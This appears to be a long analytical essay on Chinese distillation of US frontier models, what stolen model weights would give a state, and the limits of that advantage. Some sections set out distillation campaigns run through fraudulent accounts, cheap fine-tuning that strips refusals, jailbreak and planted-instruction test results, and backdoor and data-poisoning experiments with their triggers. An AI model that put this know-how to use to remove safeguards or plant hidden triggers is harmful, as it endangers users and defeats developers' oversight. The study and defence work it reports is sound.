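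In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. He did not demand its removal and suggested that the page hosting it credit his company. Users ran the model, fine-tuned it and merged it with others. Hobbyists had done the same with an image-generating model that hackers stole from NovelAI in October 2022.

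All these people were using and changing the weights within days, which supports the expectation that a captor could too. But unlike a frontier model, these models were small enough to run on ordinary computers or a few graphics cards, and anonymous hobbyists had less reason than a government to hide what they were doing.

### How distillation works

Chinese developers have had access to American frontier models mainly as customers, often unauthorised ones. For distillation, such a customer uses the stronger model as a teacher and its own model as a student:

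1. The developer gathers prompts in an area where its own model is weak, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the teacher's intermediate reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.
5. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and the training software rewards success.

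In the fourth step, the student gives some probability *p* to the token the teacher used, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce −log *p*. The technique first called distillation, in 2015, was more demanding because the student had to match the teacher's probabilities for all the possible next tokens, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Suppose a teacher gives "large" a probability of 60 per cent, "big" 30 per cent and "huge" 10 per cent. A customer usually sees only the word the model picked, but anyone who holds the weights can read all three probabilities, and can do the same at every step of every answer.

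Early attempts to copy chatbots by training other models on their answers reproduced the chatbots' style better than their knowledge. This method, known as distillation, became more useful once developers could train on long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek demonstrated this with its own R1 model in January 2025, using about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions to problems. After training on these, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in an American school mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead solved 47 per cent.

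### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract abilities from its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It added Alibaba to the accusation in June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank.

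| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

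Alibaba's campaign lasted from 22 April to 5 June 2026 and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used resellers that concealed who was asking. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Besides collecting answers to copy, DeepSeek had Claude grade other answers against a marking scheme, and those grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably did this to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. A state or firm that retrained a rival's model to suit its own politics would be doing something similar.

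Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also had an interest in its conclusion, since it has long supported limits on chip exports to China and argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for them. Even so, its evidence that these companies questioned Claude on a large scale seems fairly strong. It is harder to establish how much this improved their models.

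Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, says in *How distillation is used today* that a typical set of training examples for the imitation stage contains around a million prompts. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would fill a small part of such a set, while MiniMax's 13 million could fill several. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's campaign was too small to have had a substantial effect and may have been little more than an experiment.

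### The September 2026 advisory

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader accusation on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies described commercial developers copying competitors, and did not claim that the Chinese government had run the campaigns.

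They did claim that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, and inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale is less impressive when compared with the rest of a model's training data. If each of Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges returned 2,000 tokens, the company collected about 58 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 250 times as many. Distillation may still be important, because a token of expert reasoning late in training is worth much more than a token of ordinary web text. But a large number of requests is not enough to establish that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy.

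Some of the agencies' details also conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At most three of the 12 were available when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025.

| Chinese model | Released | American model named as a source | Released | Could the source have contributed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
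| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Only to the update of May 2025 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Only to updates from late 2025 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Only to updates from late 2025 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
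| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Only to later versions |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Only in the last weeks of training |

DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for updated versions, which accounts for some of the conflicts. It does not explain why the agencies listed Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, after the agencies' own end date of mid-2025. The agencies may have listed every American model that each company's accounts queried, without establishing which answers went into which Chinese model. Companies also use rivals' models for ordinary work. The agencies say MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code to write its own software, and their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use. The errors do not refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's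 records independently support, but they are a good reason not to rely on the advisory for what any particular model learned from another.

In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale. This claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 matters most because K3 is probably the most capable Chinese model, according to Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (quoted in its *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). Researchers soon objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

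Moonshot had little time to use Fable 5 in training K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. On 12 June the US government restricted foreigners' access to it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. It could therefore have questioned Fable 5 for about 18 days, too late to influence the pre-training of a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Some late fine-tuning was possible, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3. Fable 5 could still help Moonshot's next model.

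### Replies from Beijing and the companies

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). DeepSeek had already answered part of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company's researchers denied deliberately training on answers from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that their training data included web pages with many such answers. This is plausible, and it weakens one popular piece of evidence of distillation, that some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. A model could pick that up from the web, although Lambert attributes it to training on the American models' reasoning.

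Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the American claims unfounded and credited Chinese progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The state-run *Global Times*, which published their report, also objected that the agencies had provided no evidence.

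American developers do distil Chinese models, as the commerce ministry said. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the American investment firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American developer that used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. The American complaint is about deception and breach of contract, which the Chinese replies mostly do not address.

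### Rivals' open-weight models in military use

Rival states don't need to steal a model when its developer publishes the weights. In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and meant it for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker had used Llama 2 to study how to jam enemy electronics.

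Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban in China. Meta played down the importance of what it called "a single, outdated version" of an American model. This was a fair point because the version was small, Meta had already published a better model before the ChatBIT paper appeared, and nobody has shown that Chinese forces put ChatBIT into service. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

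Chinese forces now have good domestic models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology, and SCSP describes documented state use of both DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. If those models were trained on outputs from Claude or GPT, some American capability has reached the Chinese military indirectly. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, has published an argument for government action on these grounds, and SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) covers a claim that this is already happening. There is good evidence that Chinese forces use Chinese models, but how much of those models' usefulness came from American models is unknown.

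American forces have been warier of a rival's models. In January 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek's models in any capacity.

### American companies and Chinese weights

American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models much more readily. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent because it was good, fast and cheap. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to Chen and Li. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* describes how Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used a Chinese open model to defend itself against an intrusion. The company could run an open model on its own machines, which kept sensitive material in-house and cost less than using a frontier model.

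Some companies first retrained the models to discuss politically censored subjects. DeepSeek had trained R1 to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, and in early 2025 the American search company Perplexity tried to undo this. It identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and fine-tuned R1 on factual answers. Perplexity reported that the new version, R1 1776, discussed these topics freely and reasoned about as well as before. Microsoft released its own retrained R1 two months later, and reported that it answered 99.3 per cent of prompts on subjects that the original had blocked.

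The retraining may not have removed the censorship permanently. Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller version of R1 1776 and found that it resisted censorship at full precision. When they compressed the weights, which developers often do to save computing power, the model again gave some of the official Chinese answers. Anyone who retrained a stolen model could have the same difficulty removing behaviour its owner had trained in, and would have fewer outsiders checking the work.

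Perplexity could announce all this because DeepSeek had published R1 under a licence that let anyone change, sell and distil it. Open release removes the legal risk and the need for secrecy. Users of an open model can hire outside engineers, sell a product, report faults and learn from other users, but a government with stolen weights could do these things only within a trusted group. These companies therefore got more from the weights they downloaded than a thief could expect from a model of the same quality. Their work shows what weights make possible, but a thief would probably find it harder to benefit from them.

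### American tests of Chinese models

The US government studies rivals' AI models much as it once studied MiGs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work. In 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found them behind in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted in the agents' material. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

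In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build a working attack when given a known software weakness. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports the overall scores, and *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports the other results.

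| Test | Kimi K3 | Average of leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, cases in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 | 20 of 41 |
| Simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack from start to finish in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it beat Z.AI's GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, which scored 24 per cent.

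These tests resemble the flights of the captured MiG-21 in 1968. In both cases, testers measured the rival's product against their own under the same conditions and looked for faults. The testers of Kimi K3, however, did not need a defector to get access. They published their results a week after Moonshot released the model, and apparently four days before it posted the weights, so they presumably used the model through an online service. The captured MiG was an early version, and a published model may likewise be weaker than the models its developer keeps private or a government runs on closed networks.

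Publication also changes how officials use the results. The Air Force kept its MiG reports secret so that pilots could exploit the weaknesses they described. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek findings as proof that "American AI dominates". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited the Kimi K3 results when he called for an end to the panic over the model and defended light regulation. An agency whose superiors want good news might choose flattering tests. British participation makes the Kimi K3 results more credible, but they measure only one ability, hacking, and the leading American models may be especially good at it.

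### The remaining gap and the role of distillation

The gap is narrower on broader measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index, on which Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, according to SCSP. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points represent about four months of progress. Moonshot also released K3 five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, so K3 was between five and six months behind the American frontier. The gap had grown by November, when Epoch scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, 16 points above Kimi K3, although *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who thought it could shrink to weeks. A Chinese developer may have released a better model since July.

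Changes in the American lead do not match the timing of known distillation very well. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch's chart, the lead fell from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies describe, which began in late 2024 and were largest in 2026. This is not conclusive, because earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed. But if distillation were the main cause of the narrowing, the lead should have kept shrinking in 2025 as the campaigns grew.

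Chinese developers had other ways to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that the organisations with the most computing power, such as OpenAI and Google, produced many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, and discusses how others can replicate them. Once OpenAI had shown that a reasoning model was possible, DeepSeek knew the approach was worth pursuing, just as Soviet physicists knew a plutonium bomb would work. Chinese engineers have also contributed methods of their own.

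Distillation probably helps most when a model is starting to learn a new area. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes answers from frontier models as an efficient way to begin teaching a model to reason, but calls their overall effect oversold. Lambert thinks the benefit is greatest in fields where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, and is shrinking as reinforcement learning contributes more to the final result. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

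Distillation may also copy some skills less fully than others. American developers try to block answers that would help with hacking, so a distiller can collect fewer examples of hacking than of ordinary programming. This might partly explain why Kimi K3 trailed so much further in the hacking tests than on the general index. A state or firm that had the weights could train away the refusals and use the hacking ability directly.

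Michael Kratsios warned in an April 2026 memo, quoted by ASIS International, that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. That claim is more defensible than the agencies' later claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off distillation would set the labs back temporarily, hurting independent developers such as Moonshot more than large technology companies with their own data. To measure the effect properly, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, and no Chinese company has published such a comparison.

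## Experiments and calculations on what stolen weights provide

A captor with the weights would have all of a model's abilities as soon as it could run the model, unlike a rival that relies on distillation. Within months the captor could also remove the model's refusals and train it for new tasks, but it could not learn from the weights alone how to build the next model. Nobody has published an experiment on a stolen frontier model, but tests on open-weight models and estimates of chip stocks give a reasonable idea of what a captor could do.

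### Running one copy

The memory a model needs is the number of its weights multiplied by the size of each weight. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion weights. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up 500 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Storing them more precisely takes more memory. The table shows how many H100s would be enough to hold the weights. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, launched in 2022.

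| Model | 4 bits per weight | 8 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion weights | 0.5 terabytes, 7 chips | 1 terabyte, 13 chips | 2 terabytes, 25 chips |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 1.4 terabytes, 18 chips | 2.8 terabytes, 35 chips | 5.6 terabytes, 70 chips |

A server with eight H100s costs a few hundred thousand dollars and could hold the 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6. That would leave 140 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, enough for about 500 conversations of 8,000 tokens each. American developers keep the size of their frontier models secret, but a model ten times as large as Kimi K2.6 would fit in one of Nvidia's newer racks, which connect 72 chips and 13.4 terabytes of memory. A government able to steal the weights could almost certainly obtain that much hardware.

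### Running thousands of copies

A captor would not need a separate copy of the weights for every user. To produce the next token, the chips have to read the weights from memory, and one reading can serve many users at once. Epoch AI worked out the effect for a 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6. If *B* users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, the time in milliseconds is the larger of two quantities:

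- moving data: 869 + 0.5*B*
- doing the calculations: 1.5*B*

A single user waits 0.87 seconds for 1,000 tokens, so the rack produces about 1,150 tokens a second. With 869 users the two quantities are equal, everyone waits 1.3 seconds, and the rack produces about 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond that, extra users slow everyone down without increasing the rack's output. Real racks are less efficient, and Epoch AI put the practical maximum at about 400,000 tokens a second. One rack could therefore serve hundreds of analysts at almost the same cost as one, but once it was full, ten times the work would take ten racks. A shortage of chips would thus hardly delay a captor's first use of a model but would limit its use across a government or an army.

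AI agents are more demanding than chat users because they keep a long record of their work in view. The number of agents a captor could run at once is roughly

*N* = *S* × *r* ÷ *v*

Here *S* is the captor's stock of chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines this unit by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform compared with an H100. The output per H100-equivalent is *r*, and the speed of each agent is *v*, taken to be 35 tokens a second.

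Epoch AI's figures allow an estimate of *r*. The GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce 6 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 with 25,000 tokens in view, or 500 million with 128,000 in view. Those chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google had the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total. The total was therefore equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and the GB200s and GB300s to about 8 million. Dividing the token rates by 8 million gives an *r* of about 750 tokens a second with 25,000 tokens in view, or 62 with 128,000.

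A frontier model would need more computing power than Kimi K2.6. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the chips produced worldwide from 2025 through 2027 could support. The chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a relatively efficient model. With today's most capable models, they could match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, which is equivalent to about 33 million to 167 million agents working round the clock. A frontier agent therefore needs between 11 and 57 times as much hardware as one running on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last column of the next table assumes that a stolen frontier model needs ten times as much hardware as Kimi K2.6, which may be too favourable to the captor.

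| Stock in H100-equivalents | Agents on Kimi K2.6, 25,000 tokens in view | Agents on Kimi K2.6, 128,000 tokens | Agents on a frontier model, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 1,800 | 180 |
| 10,000 | 210,000 | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| 270,000 (a tenth of China's estimated stock) | 5.8 million | 480,000 | 48,000 |
| 1.7 million (OpenAI in 2025) | 36 million | 3 million | 300,000 |
| 2.7 million (all of China's estimated stock) | 58 million | 4.8 million | 480,000 |

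The figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which estimates that the company used about half of its computing power to serve customers. If the Chinese government took control of a third of the country's chips, it could match that amount. But OpenAI had quadrupled its computing power in each of the two previous years and has probably moved well ahead since.

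All these numbers assume chips as good at running agents as Nvidia's newer ones. A captor with older chips would do worse than the numbers imply, because they are in H100-equivalents, which count a chip's operations but not how fast it moves data. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year when computing power grew 2.6 times.

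### How many chips China could use

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached the estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services. One of the author's colleagues, who had not seen that figure, estimated how much computing power Chinese AI companies needed and got 2.8 million. The second method involved a good deal of guesswork, so the agreement may be partly luck.

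Epoch AI's own figures, in *Geopolitics of AI*, suggest a somewhat smaller stock. The median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Smuggling is hard to measure, and the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If that figure covers whole data centres, it equals roughly a million H100-equivalents, towards the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

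A government might not want to run a stolen model on all the computing power it could use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China's use of foreign cloud services amounts to about 1 million H100-equivalents this year and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Putting stolen weights on a foreign company's computers would risk exposing the theft. The government could reserve chips inside China for the stolen model, but that would take them from the country's own developers.

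Domestic production will not end the shortage soon. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces roughly 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Epoch AI expects that figure to fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one (Epoch AI, *AI chips*).

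These limits matter less to a captor that uses the model for a few valuable tasks. By the table's estimate, 1,000 H100-equivalents could keep 180 frontier agents working continuously on software weaknesses or weapons research. A captor would presumably start with its most valuable tasks, so the first thousand chips would benefit it more than the next thousand.

Training a model takes far more chips than running one. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, repeating that run in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s, compared with eight to run Kimi K2.6.

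### Removing safeguards and adding skills

Experiments on open-weight models leave little doubt that whoever stole a model could remove most of its refusals. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, for less than $200. The retrained model refused about 1 per cent of requests on two tests of harmful prompts and did about as well as before on general benchmarks. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in the same year that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals by accident. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) ranks the loss of these safeguards as a much more serious result of theft than the loss of intellectual property.

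A model may also fail to help because it never learned the subject. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed most material on biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models learned little of what was missing even after further training on 300 million tokens about the subject. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt, and a state weapons programme could supply its own documents. Filtering data this way would therefore hinder a terrorist group more than a government.

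OpenAI tested how much fine-tuning could increase the dangerous abilities of its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. It trained the larger model, which has about 117 billion weights, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The result still fell short of o3, a model whose weights OpenAI kept private. OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in a reassuring result, but it also had more skill and computing power than most attackers. The test suggests that fine-tuning mainly directs abilities a model already has, and a stolen frontier model would start with much greater abilities.

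Fine-tuning for a new task could take weeks. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 within a month of its release, although only to undo censorship, not to teach it a new skill. Fine-tuning for military work would probably take longer, because the captor would have to collect examples that the owner never had and then check the results.

### What the weights reveal about how the model was built

The weights reveal most of the architecture. A participant in the online forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be* explains that a weight file lists the size and usually the name of each block of numbers, so an engineer could work out many of the layers. The file might not identify the activation function, a simple mathematical step that each unit applies to its output, but there are only a few standard ones to try. Another participant guessed that rebuilding the rest could take one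 person anywhere from many months to millions of years, depending on how unusual the design was. Both thought a thief who could reach the weights would probably get some of the code too.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how used to build and run models, are only partly visible in the finished weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes techniques used throughout a model's development, based on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. The last column of the table is a judgement about how much a captor could recover from the weights.

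| Kind of insight | Example | Could a captor recover it from the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How the network divides work among its parts | Mostly |
| Data selection | How the developer cleaned and mixed its training text | Very little, apart from passages the model memorised |
| Training methods | How fast to adjust the weights at each stage | Very little |
| Fine-tuning methods | Training on people's ratings of answers | The effects, but not the method |
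| Serving methods | Software that runs the model cheaply for many users | Mostly not |

Banerjee describes an exception. If a developer had trained a model on its own internal documents, a captor could learn some of the developer's secrets by questioning the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that developers control the use of algorithmic insights as training data.

Insights can also stay useful for longer than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. They give the example of training on human feedback. A rival that had learned the technique before it was published would have gained no model, but could have made all its later ones more useful. It would still have needed chips, data and engineers to apply the technique.

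Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a year, that reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 2^(12/8), or nearly three. Suppose a captor has a tenth as many chips as the owner and its algorithms are a year behind. It would then be training its next model with the equivalent of about a thirtieth of the owner's computing power, and the stolen weights would do little to change that. The estimate stops in 2023, before reasoning models became common, so the current rate may be different.

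### How quickly a stolen model falls behind

A stolen model keeps its abilities, but its advantage over other models shrinks. If the thief's own best model is *g* months behind the stolen one and both sides improve at the same pace, the thief will build an equally good model after about *g* months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 by five to six months, so if China had stolen Fable 5 on its release date, it would have gained about half a year.

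A state with no good models of its own would not keep the advantage much longer, because it could soon download a similar model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Stealing a model before its release would extend the advantage by however long the developer had planned to keep it private.

Faster progress has shortened the useful life of a stolen model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its general index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. By November, a thief who took Fable 5 in June 2026 would have been 11 points behind the next Anthropic model to set a record, or more than nine months of progress at the recent average rate.

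A stolen model also becomes expensive to run compared with newer models that can do the same work. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Even at the lowest rate, a captor using a year-old stolen model would spend nine times as much on each task as a captor using an efficient new model. For a captor short of chips, this could be a stronger reason to replace the stolen model than its lower scores.

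A stolen model good enough to translate intercepted messages or write routine software will still be good enough for that next year. It will become less useful for hacking, because the target's defenders will be using newer models to find and repair the same weaknesses.

### The Farewell affair

A captor also has to consider whether the owner expected the theft and prepared for it. The best-known precedent began in 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB branch that collected Western technology, started passing documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He supplied about 4,000 documents, including lists of the technology Soviet industry wanted and the names of more than 200 officers collecting it. President François Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July.

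Gus Weiss, who worked on technology policy for the US National Security Council, described the American response in a CIA journal in 1996. The documents showed what the KGB was looking for, so Weiss proposed letting it find altered versions. By his account, American companies helped prepare them, and flawed computer chips, turbines and factory plans reached the Soviet Union.

Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force who had also been on the council's staff, added a more dramatic story in a 2004 memoir. He wrote that the KGB had stolen pipeline control software from a Canadian company, and that the Americans had hidden a fault in it. By his account, the software worked normally for a while, then ran the pumps and valves so that too much pressure built up. This caused a huge explosion in Siberia in the summer of 1982, which Reed said American satellites detected.

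The evidence for the explosion is poor. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had led the KGB in the Siberian region of Tyumen, replied that the only pipeline explosion there that year was in April, was caused by bad construction and killed nobody. Other sceptics doubt that Soviet pipelines then relied on software that could have caused such an explosion. Weiss mentioned flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion. No government has published satellite images or damage reports that support Reed. Former Soviet officials had reason to deny an embarrassing loss, but a disaster of the size Reed described should have left more evidence.

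Weiss's account of the wider deception is more credible because he took part in it, but he also had reason to present it as a success and gave few details that outsiders could check. The deception may have harmed the Soviet Union even if most of the faults never worked as intended, because engineers who learned that some stolen designs were false would have had to test the genuine ones too, as Soviet physicists had done with the American bomb design.

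An AI developer would find this kind of deception difficult. Planting a harmful fault in the model it sold could hurt its own customers. It could instead leave a decoy model for thieves to find, but they could compare its answers with those of the public version. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list deliberate misinformation, or "canary traps", among measures against skilled state-backed thieves. In a canary trap, the owner gives each person a slightly different version of a secret, so a leaked copy shows who leaked it.

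### Experiments on backdoors

A backdoor would be easier to hide in a model's weights than a flaw would be in a turbine. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. In an earlier experiment, *BAFFLE* (2022), backdoors in agents that learned from recorded experience still worked after the researchers fine-tuned the agents on clean data for a tenth as long as the original training.

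A state that steals a model could also inherit a backdoor that the owner doesn't know about. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, using only 250 poisoned documents in each. Outsiders could supply such documents because developers train on enormous quantities of public text, to which anyone can contribute.

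*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that poisoned data can look harmless on its own but create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data. The researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German. That copy then wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user named Michael. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the second copy answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not.

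The table gives their main results, including those for Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model with about 4 billion weights.

| Behaviour when the trigger appears | Model | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in German | Gemma-3-4b-it | 0% | 98.7% |
| Writes as if in the 19th century | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Writes as if in the 19th century | Gemma-3-4b-it | At most 10.0% | 77.3% |
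| Gives harmful or hostile answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
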